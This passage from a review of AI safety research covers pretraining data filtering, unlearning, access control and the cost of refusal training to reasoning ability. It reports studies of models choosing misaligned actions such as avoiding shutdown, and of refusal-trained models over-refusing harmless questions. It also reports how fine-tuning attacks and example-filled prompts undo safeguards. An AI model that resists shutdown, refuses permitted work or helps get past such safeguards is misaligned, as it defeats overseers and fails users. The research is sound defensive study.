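The models were tiny by current standards and trained on very little text. A larger model has more dimensions to spread its concepts over, but it also learns more concepts, so it's unclear from the argument about entanglement whether the benefit would grow or shrink. The best share of toxic text may change too. Under steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% and rose beyond that. Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the right share for their own models by experiment.

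Adding 4chan to clean text also differs somewhat from leaving the filter off. A filter applied to ordinary web pages removes novels, song lyrics and angry comment threads, much of which is milder than 4chan. Li and colleagues showed that adding concentrated abuse can help with later correction, but the documents a typical filter removes may not help as much.

The benefit also depends on someone steering or tuning the model after pretraining. A company that serves the model itself can always do this. But if a company publishes the base model's weights, anyone who skips this step gets a model that is more toxic than one trained on clean text.

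### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

Developers can modify harmful text instead of deleting it or training on it unchanged. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* tested this approach on small models. Another language model rewrote harmful passages to keep the useful information and explain the danger. The most harmful passages became conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. In some versions, the researchers also scattered a special warning tag through harmful examples so that the model would learn to expect the tag near such material.

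One model got this material from the start of pretraining, another after 20% and a third after 60%. The second and third trained only on text judged safe until they got it. A fourth model trained only on safe text throughout, so it is equivalent to a filtered model.

With ordinary sampling, in which the model picks each token at random from the most likely candidates, the filtered base model was the least safe of the four, meaning it was the most likely to continue a harmful prompt in a harmful way. The models that started getting the rewritten material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, and they also did best after instruction training. After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, which can weaken a model's safety training, the 20% model did best.

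Another experiment used SafeBeam, a decoding method that uses the warning tag. SafeBeam generates ten candidate continuations in parallel and repeatedly discards the half in which the model assigns the tag the highest probability of coming next. With SafeBeam, the safest model was the one trained with the tags from the beginning. In probe tests, its activations also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly.

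This complicates the case for clearer representations, because the model with the clearest representation of harm was the safest only under SafeBeam, which directly uses what the model has learned about harm. Li and colleagues found something somewhat similar, in that toxic pretraining greatly improved the results of steering but hardly improved those of supervised fine-tuning. A clear representation probably helps most when the later safety measure uses it, although the large gain from preference tuning suggests that the measure doesn't have to use it explicitly.

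Introducing rewritten material early didn't reduce capability. Average scores on seven benchmarks were 37.2% for the model trained with it from the start, 36.7% for the model that started 20% of the way through training, 35.6% for the one that started at 60%, and 36.1% for the filtered model. Nearly all of the gap between the filtered model and the one with rewritten material from the start comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where they scored 6.0% and 12.7%. Without that test, their averages are 41.1% and 41.3%. Filtering out facts that rewriting would have preserved can't fully explain the TriviaQA gap, because the 60% model scored only 5.8% on that test despite training on rewritten material for the last 40% of its run.

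The effect on over-refusal depended on the decoding method. The researchers gave the models harmless requests from the Alpaca dataset and had GPT-4o-mini sort the answers into helpful, unhelpful, partly refused and fully refused. With ordinary sampling, introducing the material at the start or after 20% of pretraining made the models refuse slightly less often. With SafeBeam, earlier introduction led to modestly more refusals, though more of the remaining answers were helpful. Alpaca's requests don't sound dangerous, unlike those in XSTest and OR-Bench, so this test may understate how often these models would refuse harmless requests that do.

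The paper acknowledges a weakness in its design, since models that started on the safety material earlier also trained on more of it. It argues that timing must matter as well, because safety didn't rise steadily with the amount. That is a fair point, but the repeated measurements behind the safety results vary only the sampling of answers, not the pretraining. With a different pretraining seed, the 20% and 60% models might well rank in the opposite order.

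### Whether the findings conflict

Longpre and colleagues found that the most heavily filtered models produced the least toxic text, while the timing study found that its filtered model was the least safe. These results are compatible because the two studies made different comparisons. Longpre and colleagues compared their filtered models with models trained on unfiltered text. The timing study compared its filtered model with three that had trained on explanations of harm and examples of refusal, and it had no model trained on raw harmful text. It therefore shows that filtering alone is worse than filtering combined with those explanations and examples. It does not show that filtering is worse than doing nothing.

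The studies also measured different behaviour. Toxicity scores measure how offensive a model's language is, while the timing study mostly measured whether the model complied with harmful requests. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, for example by politely explaining how to pick a lock or by refusing in foul language.

Li and colleagues and the timing study agree more closely, since both found that a model with no exposure to harmful material can be harder to make safe later. They disagree about what form that exposure should take, and neither tested the other's version. Raw 4chan text made the base model more toxic until someone corrected the model. Rewritten text seems to avoid that problem, but another language model has to produce it, and that model's mistakes enter the training data.

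All three studies concern how a model behaves, and one hypothesis is that filtering works for knowledge but not for behavioural tendencies. If so, toxicity may be an especially poor target for a filter. A model can pick up an abusive tone from a small amount of text, whereas instructions for making a particular toxin appear in relatively few documents, and a filter might remove nearly all of them.

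## Removing dangerous knowledge from pretraining data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether filtering pretraining data can keep a model ignorant of biological threats. Because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, the paper also tested whether the ignorance would survive such training.

### A filter for biological threats

The filter starts with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers on risky areas of biology. A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data. This first stage is only a text search, so it takes almost no computation, and it clears about 92% of documents. A classifier then reads the rest and drops those that seem to concern biological threats. Building the filter and running it on all the training text took 0.83% as much computation as training the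 model.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more scientific and instructional text. Their "strong" filter removed every document the blocklist flagged, including 8.4% of the main pretraining data. Their "weak" filter did the same for the main data, but for the last 50 billion tokens it also used the classifier, which kept about half of the flagged documents. They replaced the removed documents so that every model trained on the same amount of text. The study by Longpre and colleagues lacked this control.

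To measure dangerous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts related to biological weapons but not hazardous in themselves. A model can answer many of the original questions without knowing these facts. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models got more than half the answers right without seeing the questions. The researchers therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly this way. They also ran a version that presents each option separately and takes the one the model rates most likely to follow the question as its answer. Random guessing scores 25% on either version.

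| Test (% correct) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Threat-related biology, options unseen | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

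When the models can't see the answer options, the filtered ones do about as well as guessing. Any loss of general ability was very small. Across the four general tests, the weakly filtered model averaged 57.9% and the unfiltered model 56.1%, but nearly all of that gain comes from LAMBADA. LAMBADA scores also jumped by 8 to 10 points when the researchers gave the models extra practice at multiple-choice questions. Without LAMBADA, the averages are 59.0% for the unfiltered model, 58.3% for the strong filter and 59.2% for the weak one.

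### How long the protection lasts

To simulate an attack, O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers of the kind the filter was designed to remove. The filtered models resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within a few hundred steps.

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning (training a finished model to lose a capability). Circuit breaking trains small add-ons that scramble the model's activations on harmful text and preserve them on harmless text. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models' scores on threat-related biology didn't change. Companies often fine-tune open-weight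 models on their own documents, so they could accidentally undo this kind of unlearning.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that ten thousand steps is not many, because anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands more. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing data filtering would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the real obstacle is obtaining the data. WMDP, which covers more than biology, cost over $200,000 to make, and a dataset of truly hazardous information might be harder to assemble.

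Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The effect on viral proteins was greater in larger models. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights. However, the researchers already had those sequences. An attacker would have to spend much more to find and check the missing material, so the protection from filtering seems to depend heavily on how difficult that is.

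### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of threat-related papers, then tested their models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models answered well. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore use facts it never learned.

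The researchers point out that a person with the same search tool could read the page. This is a fair reply when the model only repeats a fact. It is weaker when the model can explain a difficult paper to a beginner or combine several papers, and a multiple-choice test of small models can't show how much those abilities would matter.

Circuit breaking does better here, since models with it failed to answer even when the prompt included the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues built models with all four combinations of filtering and circuit breaking, and those with both resisted the widest range of attacks. For instance, circuit breaking made the filtered models robust to prompts containing 16 worked examples. However, no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

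The team also added false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping to confuse the model further. This often made the filtered models better at the threat-related questions. The researchers suspect that even false information about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

If an article about indoor farming mentions salmonella in one sentence, a document filter has to keep or drop the whole article, but a token filter can remove just the words about the disease. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared the two approaches on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

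The filter removed medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, though nobody wants to remove medicine from a real model. Models this small have no dangerous abilities to measure, but they do learn some medicine. Medicine is also closely related to biology, which the filter should leave alone, just as a filter for biological weapons should leave vaccine research alone.

Rathi and Radford tried two kinds of token filtering. In loss masking, the model still sees the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

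The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token. Document filtering therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and still misses a fair amount of medical text.

To compare filters across model sizes, the researchers calculated a compute slowdown: the computation used to train a filtered model, divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal.

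The 7,000-fold slowdown is easier to picture as a difference in model size. In this series, training computation grows roughly with the square of the number of weights, so a filtered model with 1.8 billion weights is about as good at medical text as an unfiltered one with roughly 20 million (1.8 billion/√7,000). That is smaller than the smallest model in the series, so the exact multiple probably relies on extending the trend.

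The slowdown also grew with model size. An unfiltered model's medical loss tends to fall in proportion to C^(−a), where C is the computation used in training. Filtering makes it fall more slowly, in proportion to C^(−b), with b smaller than a. Leaving out constants, a filtered model trained with computation C₁ has the same loss as an unfiltered model trained with C₂ = C₁^(b/a). The slowdown is the ratio C₁/C₂, or C₁^(1 − b/a), which rises with C₁. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses.

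On two medical exams, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and did not affect their scores in other subjects. In free conversation, the models often produced fluent nonsense. When the researchers asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly gave contaminated food as the cause, while a model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media.

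Answers like that are themselves a side effect, because removing the data removes the knowledge without training the model to acknowledge that it is missing. A developer would still want to train the model to decline such questions.

### How filtering affects refusal training

Research on toxicity suggests that a model will have difficulty recognising questions about a topic removed from its pretraining data, since a model that has seen little abuse is worse at recognising it. Rathi and Radford expected that a model might similarly need to know some medicine to recognise a medical question.

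The researchers fine-tuned their largest models, which they had already trained to chat, to refuse common health questions in a single sentence and answer general requests normally. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds, repeating the training with three random seeds.

The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing general requests notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused general requests almost as often as health questions.

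So two filters with the same target had opposite effects on a later stage of training. Rathi and Radford suggest that token removal helps because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It has hardly seen any medical terms, so they stand out, and the model learns to refuse anything that contains them. Toxicity is harder to recognise because abusive text is mostly made up of ordinary words, which the model has seen many times in harmless settings.

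If they are right, a model trained with token removal should be able to separate medicine from everything else but have trouble separating one branch of medicine from another. The researchers tested this on small models, using probes to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. The token-filtered models did much worse at this than the unfiltered and document-filtered ones, but about as well as both at separating either branch from non-medical text. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would find it hard to teach it to refuse questions about infections while still answering questions about the brain.

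The explanation also fits the weaker result for loss masking, since that model was still trained on medical words as context, which made them less unfamiliar to it. It explains less well why document filtering did so badly. Medical words may have survived in the documents the filter kept, leaving them neither familiar nor clearly foreign to the model.

The harm from document filtering also depended on how the researchers taught the refusals. When they trained the models to output a single refusal symbol instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model did only slightly worse than the unfiltered one and refused few general requests. Token removal helped with both kinds of refusal, so its benefit is a more reliable result than the harm from document filtering.

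Neither experiment included the questions most likely to cause over-refusal. None of the general requests were about medicine, and Rathi and Radford don't report refusal rates for biology. A model that refuses whatever looks unfamiliar might also refuse harmless questions about obscure subjects.

### Unlearning as an alternative

Unlearning takes much less compute to try than filtering because it doesn't require pretraining a new model. Rathi and Radford compared their filters with RMU, one of the best unlearning methods, which trains a model to produce random activations when it processes the unwanted subject. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model.

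Immediately after unlearning, the RMU model had the highest loss on medical text, three times that of the model trained with token removal. But its loss fell steeply within a couple of fine-tuning steps, and at the largest size it needed only one-thirteenth as many tokens to recover as the token-removal model. A developer who tested the models only before an attack would have chosen RMU, the weaker safeguard.

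Document filtering had a much smaller advantage, with RMU needing only 1.5 times fewer tokens. O'Brien and colleagues, who also filtered documents, reported that their models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with post-training safeguards. Their study used a different subject and larger models, and Rathi and Radford found that the gap widens as models grow. Even so, the advantage of document filtering over unlearning is less settled than that of token removal.

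Developers can also combine the two ideas. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models on filtered text and periodically adjusted the weights to make the models worse at predicting medical text. For models with a billion weights, an attacker had to train on over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to reach the unfiltered model's loss as after filtering alone. This suppression can also make a model worse at predicting the text it is supposed to learn, but they found that the trade-off improved as models grew.

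### Knowledge and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering pretraining data creates lasting safeguards when it targets precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not when it targets tendencies. Their examples of tendencies include toxicity and going along with harmful requests, the second of which requires no precise information.

To test this, they compared two existing chat models with 1.7 billion weights, one of which had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and it was much easier to manipulate with a prompt full of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. This supports the hypothesis, but not very strongly, because the test differed from the biology experiment in three ways, any of which might explain part of the contrast. The models were a quarter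 of the size, they had already had chat training, and the researchers scored them on compliance with harmful requests instead of factual questions.

The medical results support the claim about knowledge, but medicine made up a large part of Rathi and Radford's data, so the knowledge doesn't have to be rare if the filter is precise enough.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report results in *Alignment Pretraining* that fit the hypothesis less well, because filtering reduced a model's tendency to choose misaligned actions. They removed most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines, from the training data of a model with 6.9 billion weights. The test described situations in which an AI must choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The unfiltered base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%. On another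 set of questions, the figures were 40% and 22%.

Adding invented documents in which AI systems behaved well reduced misalignment more than filtering did. The researchers trained a model on data that kept the AI discussion and included these documents, which made up about 1% of the total. It chose the misaligned action only 9% of the time on the first set of questions and 6% on the second. Another model, trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI, was less misaligned than the unfiltered model after both had the same post-training. Similarly, the 4chan models of Li and colleagues were easier to correct.

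These results show that filtering can affect a model's tendencies, but they don't refute O'Brien and colleagues' claim, which is about safeguards that last. A drop in a base model's score doesn't show how well the model would resist an attack.

A fairer test would compare three models of the same size, one trained on unfiltered text, one on text with a subject such as virology removed, and one on text with examples of a tendency such as flattery removed. Both filters would remove the same share of the text, and all three models would get the same post-training. The researchers would then fine-tune each filtered model on the text removed from its training data and count the tokens it needed to match the unfiltered model. If the hypothesis is right, the knowledge should take far more tokens to restore than the tendency.

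The test should also include widespread knowledge and a rare tendency, because the hypothesis mixes up whether material is knowledge with how widely it is spread. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. French is knowledge, but it would be hard to remove with a document filter. If filters failed on widespread knowledge and worked on rare tendencies, then how widely the material is spread would matter, rather than whether it is knowledge.

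### The cost to legitimate biology and medicine

The blocklist used by O'Brien and colleagues includes "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" (a birth defect), "bioinformatics" and the name of an HIV drug. The filter flags a document only if it contains at least two listed terms, but plenty of ordinary medical writing would contain two. When the researchers tested the blocklist on a mix of scientific papers and web pages, only 44% of the documents it flagged were about threats.

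Another of the paper's filters dropped a flagged document only if the classifier gave some part of it at least an even chance of being threat-related. This removed 0.94% of the main pretraining data, compared with 8.4% for the strong filter, which used the blocklist alone. By that standard, roughly eight in nine of the documents that the strong filter discarded were probably harmless.

This loss would hardly change scores on the general tests in the table above, because few of their questions concern virology or immunology. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists errors and harm to data quality among the difficulties of filtering.

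A better classifier would reduce the waste, but part of the conflict arises because subjects overlap. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an attempt to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. A weak filter dropped only the biology articles, while a strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. Developers have to choose between leaving in some of the knowledge they want to remove and losing related subjects.

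The paper's own method directs what the model learns from flagged articles into a reserved group of weights, then erases those weights after training. At the same loss on the text worth keeping, this removed more biology knowledge than either filter. It was also less affected by labelling mistakes.

### Separate models for vetted users

A developer can also keep the knowledge and restrict who can access it. Rathi and Radford propose offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The developer could make the fully capable model by training the filtered one further on the removed text. Rathi and Radford expect this to be fairly efficient for the developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. Given the results on protein models, that expectation seems reasonable only if the text is hard to obtain.

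O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a database of the sensitive material. They found that a filtered model can still use whatever appears in its prompt, which is a weakness of filtering but would here let one set of weights serve everyone. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) instead separates the sensitive knowledge inside the model. Its experiments use a model with about 800 million weights and a separate module for each of four sensitive subjects, so a developer could in principle give each user access only to the subjects they need.

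All three arrangements require the developer to keep control of the unfiltered model, the database or the modules, so they don't help legitimate researchers who need to run an open-weight model on their own computers. Vetting also tends to favour people at large institutions, and a student or a doctor at a small clinic may find it hard to qualify. If the developer keeps a fully capable model, thieves could steal its weights, and the model would still need the refusals and classifiers that protect an unfiltered model today.

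## Refusal training and the reasoning ability of models

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model and changes how the model responds when someone asks for it. It takes far fewer resources than filtering the pretraining data, since a developer needs only a trained model and perhaps a thousand examples. But it adjusts the same weights the model uses to solve equations and write programs, and in several experiments it has made models much worse at both.

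### The alignment tax

Researchers were discussing this side effect, which they called the "alignment tax", before reasoning models existed. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested for it with a very mild intervention, a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. The prompt made small language models worse at other tasks, presumably by confusing them, but the larger models, which had up to 52 billion weights, did about equally well with or without it.

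If aligning a model makes it less capable, a loss known as a "tax", developers have a reason not to align it. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) therefore calls for alignment methods with a low tax.

In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions become the reward. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this training badly hurt the performance of small models. Models with 13 and 52 billion weights did better on standard tests than before the training when the prompt contained no worked examples, and equally well when it contained some. They warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

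In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked how the abilities of a 3-billion-parameter model changed during training. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. They tried several remedies, including stopping early and penalising large changes to the weights. These preserved more of the old abilities but led to a lower reward.

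The best compromise, and one of the simplest, was to take a weighted average of the model's weights from before and after the training. If θ₀ is the weights before and θ₁ the weights after, the developer uses (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁ and chooses α between 0 and 1. A refined version, with a different α for each of three groups of layers, raised the reading score of Zephyr, a 7-billion-weight model, from 37.5 to 38.9. Its win rate against GPT-4 also rose, from 8.1% to 9.3%, so the gain in reading didn't make its answers to users worse. Lin and colleagues say that their method greatly reduces the tax but doesn't eliminate it.

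### What refusals cost a reasoning model

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied models that reason at length before answering. Their main example was s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model that other researchers had fine-tuned on long worked solutions. Huang and colleagues trained it further with five passes over 1,000 safety examples.

One comparison used two sets of examples, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. In DirectRefusal, the model's reasoning before every refusal is the single sentence "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, before declining, the model thinks through each request at length, including why someone might ask and what harm could follow.

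They then tested the models on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). To measure the models' harmfulness, they asked them 1,000 harmful questions and had a moderation model judge the answers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
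| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but halved the reasoning score, leaving the model worse at reasoning than before it had any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by only 7 points and halved the rate of harmful answers.

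In the first two rows, learning to reason more than tripled the share of harmful answers, which is why a developer would need this training. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found a smaller increase without changing the models' weights. Unsafe answers rose by 2 to 9 percentage points when they switched on the thinking mode of four Qwen3 models.

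Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, using GPQA as the reasoning test. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. Safety training can also weaken reasoning without reducing harmful answers. SafeChain lowered the score of one of the models, LIMO, by 8 points, while LIMO's rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

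The exact size of these losses is uncertain. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, also trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, with what appear to be the same settings. Their version scored 74.4% on MATH500, compared with the other team's 48.8%, although the two teams' scores for the original model were within a point of each other. Both teams found large losses, but neither compared the result with a model trained for the same amount on harmless data, so some of the loss may come from making five passes over a small, repetitive dataset, whatever its content.

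### Why the stronger safeguard cost more

Training on DirectRefusal exposed the model to the same one-sentence thought 5,000 times. A model can learn a fixed sentence very quickly, which explains why the refusals became so reliable. But the dataset contained no ordinary questions to teach the model when it should still think at length, so the easiest pattern to learn was to think briefly and then decline, whatever the question. A model that carries even part of this habit over to competition mathematics will do badly, because it has to work through those problems to solve them.

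Training with SafeChain preserves long reasoning, so it harms the model's mathematical ability less than DirectRefusal does. Long reasoning also gives the model more opportunity to reach a harmful answer. One test question asked for the "f word" in Spanish. The original model reasoned for over 700 words and gave the right word. The SafeChain model also reasoned at length and tried to help, but wrongly concluded that no such word exists. The DirectRefusal model produced its usual single sentence of reasoning and refused.

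A Spanish student might well ask that question, yet the moderation model classified both attempts to answer it as harmful. Some of DirectRefusal's apparent safety may therefore be over-refusal. Xie and colleagues found evidence of this in a smaller model, s1.1-7B. Before DirectRefusal training, it answered all the safe questions they took from XSTest, but afterwards it answered only half of them, often declining with the sentence it had memorised.

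Huang and colleagues don't report how long their models spent on the mathematics problems. If the explanation is right, the DirectRefusal model should have spent much less time than the original model, and its accuracy should have fallen most on the problems that need the most steps.

### Defining the tax

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give a formal definition. Let J(θ) be the average score of a model with weights θ on harmless reasoning problems. If safety training changes the weights from θ₀ to θ, the change in reasoning is

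Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀),

and the safety tax is −Δ when Δ is negative and zero otherwise. In their experiments, a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion weights averaged 65.50 on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. After training on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 refusals with careful reasoning, it averaged 61.46. So Δ = 61.46 − 65.50 = −4.04, and the tax is 4.04 points. With Sun and colleagues' own method, also called SAVeR², the model averaged 64.82, which is a tax of 0.68.

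An average can hide a large loss on a single test. Under SAVeR², the 7-billion-weight model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The average across all five tests fell by only 0.68 points, because three of the other tests improved slightly and one didn't change. The average therefore understates the loss for people who use the model for programming.

The average can also depend on very few questions. A 14-billion-parameter model's average rose from 73.35 to 73.84 under SAVeR², so by the definition it had no tax. But its AIME score rose from 66.7% to 70.0%, which is one more problem solved out of 30. Without that problem, the average would have fallen to about 73.17, a small tax.

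Counting gains as zero also biases the measure slightly upward. If safety training has no real effect, the score will still fall by chance about half the time. Because only the falls count toward the tax, the average measured tax over many experiments would be positive even though the true tax is zero. It is better to report Δ itself, with its uncertainty.

### Another model's style of reasoning

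Developers usually take safety examples from a different, stronger model. Xie and colleagues suspect that this causes most of the damage, because the training pulls the model away from its own way of reasoning.

Refusal examples worded unlike the model's own writing could plausibly do more harm to its mathematical ability. For each token in an example, training raises the model's score for that token with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it. If the example is close to what the model would have written, p might typically be 0.9 and the strength 0.1. If the wording is foreign to the model, p might be 0.1 and the strength 0.9, which is nine times as large. Stronger updates change the weights more, including weights the model needs for mathematics.

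To test this, Xie and colleagues had the model rewrite the reasoning and the final refusal in each safety example separately, in its own words, before training it on them. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it, a filter rejected it and the researchers used the original text. They call the method distribution-grounded refinement (DGR).

The experiments used s1.1-7B and three datasets, including STAR-1 and R1-ACT. STAR-1 contains long, careful reasoning. R1-ACT gives each example the same three steps: understand the request, judge whether it is harmful, and work out a response. The safety score is the average percentage of safe responses across three sets of harmful requests.

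| Training data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safety, original data | Safety, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | – | 38.3 | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

Rewriting clearly helped and reduced safety only slightly. It recovered 30.2 of the 39.3 points lost to DirectRefusal, although the remaining 9-point loss is still large. On the 32-billion-parameter model, DirectRefusal lowered the reasoning average from 68.4 to 47.0, and rewriting brought it back to 60.1. Safety fell from 97.0 to 93.9, mostly because the model complied more often with the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak.

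It is less clear whether these results support the explanation, because rewriting changes more than the style. A model that puts "I should not answer this question!" into its own words a thousand times will presumably produce varied thoughts, many of them longer than the original. The benefit could come from the variety or the length rather than the match with the model's own style.

The three datasets give some reason to suspect this. Rewriting recovered 77% of the loss from DirectRefusal, which repeats one sentence, and 58% of the loss from R1-ACT, which repeats one structure. It recovered only 20% of the loss from STAR-1, the least formulaic of the three. If foreign style were the main problem, rewriting STAR-1 should have helped more than it did. A useful control would be to have a *different* model rewrite DirectRefusal, matching the length and variety of the first rewrites. If reasoning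 recovered just as well, style would not be the cause.

When Xie and colleagues increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%, and the model's solutions to mathematics problems looked less and less like those of the untrained model. When they kept the total at 600 and varied how many examples they rewrote, accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten.

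They take this correlation as evidence that drifting from the original style damages reasoning. But a model that stops working through problems for any reason will produce solutions that are both different and wrong. The numbers are also noisy, since training on 600 original examples gave 16.4% in one experiment and 29.0% in the other.

A result from Huang and colleagues fits the style explanation better. Training on SafeChain, which comes from a large DeepSeek model, lowered another DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only 1 point, while it lowered the scores of the two models trained on other reasoning data by 7 and 8 points. But it also improved the DeepSeek model's safety less than it improved that of s1.1-32B, so the smaller drop may partly reflect weaker training.

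### Limiting the change to the weights

A developer can also keep the original examples and restrict how much training on them can change the model. LoRA, a common method, freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to each chosen weight matrix. In its smallest form, the addition to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is the product of one column and one row, so training adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. That is enough to learn a simple behaviour such as refusing, but it leaves little capacity to disrupt anything complicated.

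*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that this smallest form gave the best balance between safety and reasoning. Models trained this way on refusals were about as safe as fully retrained ones and stayed close to their original scores in mathematics, science and coding. This is evidence against style as the main cause, because refusals written elsewhere did little damage when training could change less of the model.

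Xie and colleagues combined a version of LoRA with rewritten data and got a reasoning average of 59.2, slightly above the untrained model's 57.8, with a safety score of 98.7. Their model trained on the original data is not a useful comparison, because it scored exactly the same as the untrained model on all three safety tests, so the training evidently hadn't worked. Even a small addition to a model can do considerable harm. The adapters of Lowet and Kurzeja lowered one model's coding score by over 40%.

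Xie and colleagues describe another method, RPSA, which freezes only the weights that matter most for reasoning. It finds them using Fisher information, which is large when a small change to a weight would greatly alter the model's outputs. This leaves the model more freedom to learn safe behaviour, but it protects only the kinds of reasoning the developer used to choose the weights.

Latif and colleagues trained all the weights of a 3-billion-parameter model while pulling them back towards their starting values. In each round, they made 30 randomly altered copies of the model, scored them for safety and helpfulness, and moved the weights towards the better copies. With only 30 training prompts, the model became safer and kept most of its accuracy in mathematics. The same Claude model scored the copies during training and judged the final model's safety, so some of the improvement may be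 specific to that judge's scoring.

### Rewards and conflicting gradients

SAVeR² uses reinforcement learning, so the model mostly learns from its own attempts instead of another model's text. After a short warm-up on 100 written examples, it trains on both harmful requests and ordinary problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. Programs check the mathematics answers and run the code. For harmful requests, GPT-4o gives separate scores for whether the model considered safety in its reasoning, avoided harmful content, gave an answer consistent with its reasoning, and offered something useful with the refusal. Sun and colleagues call all these rewards "verifiable", but the term is too strong for those that depend on GPT-4o's judgement.

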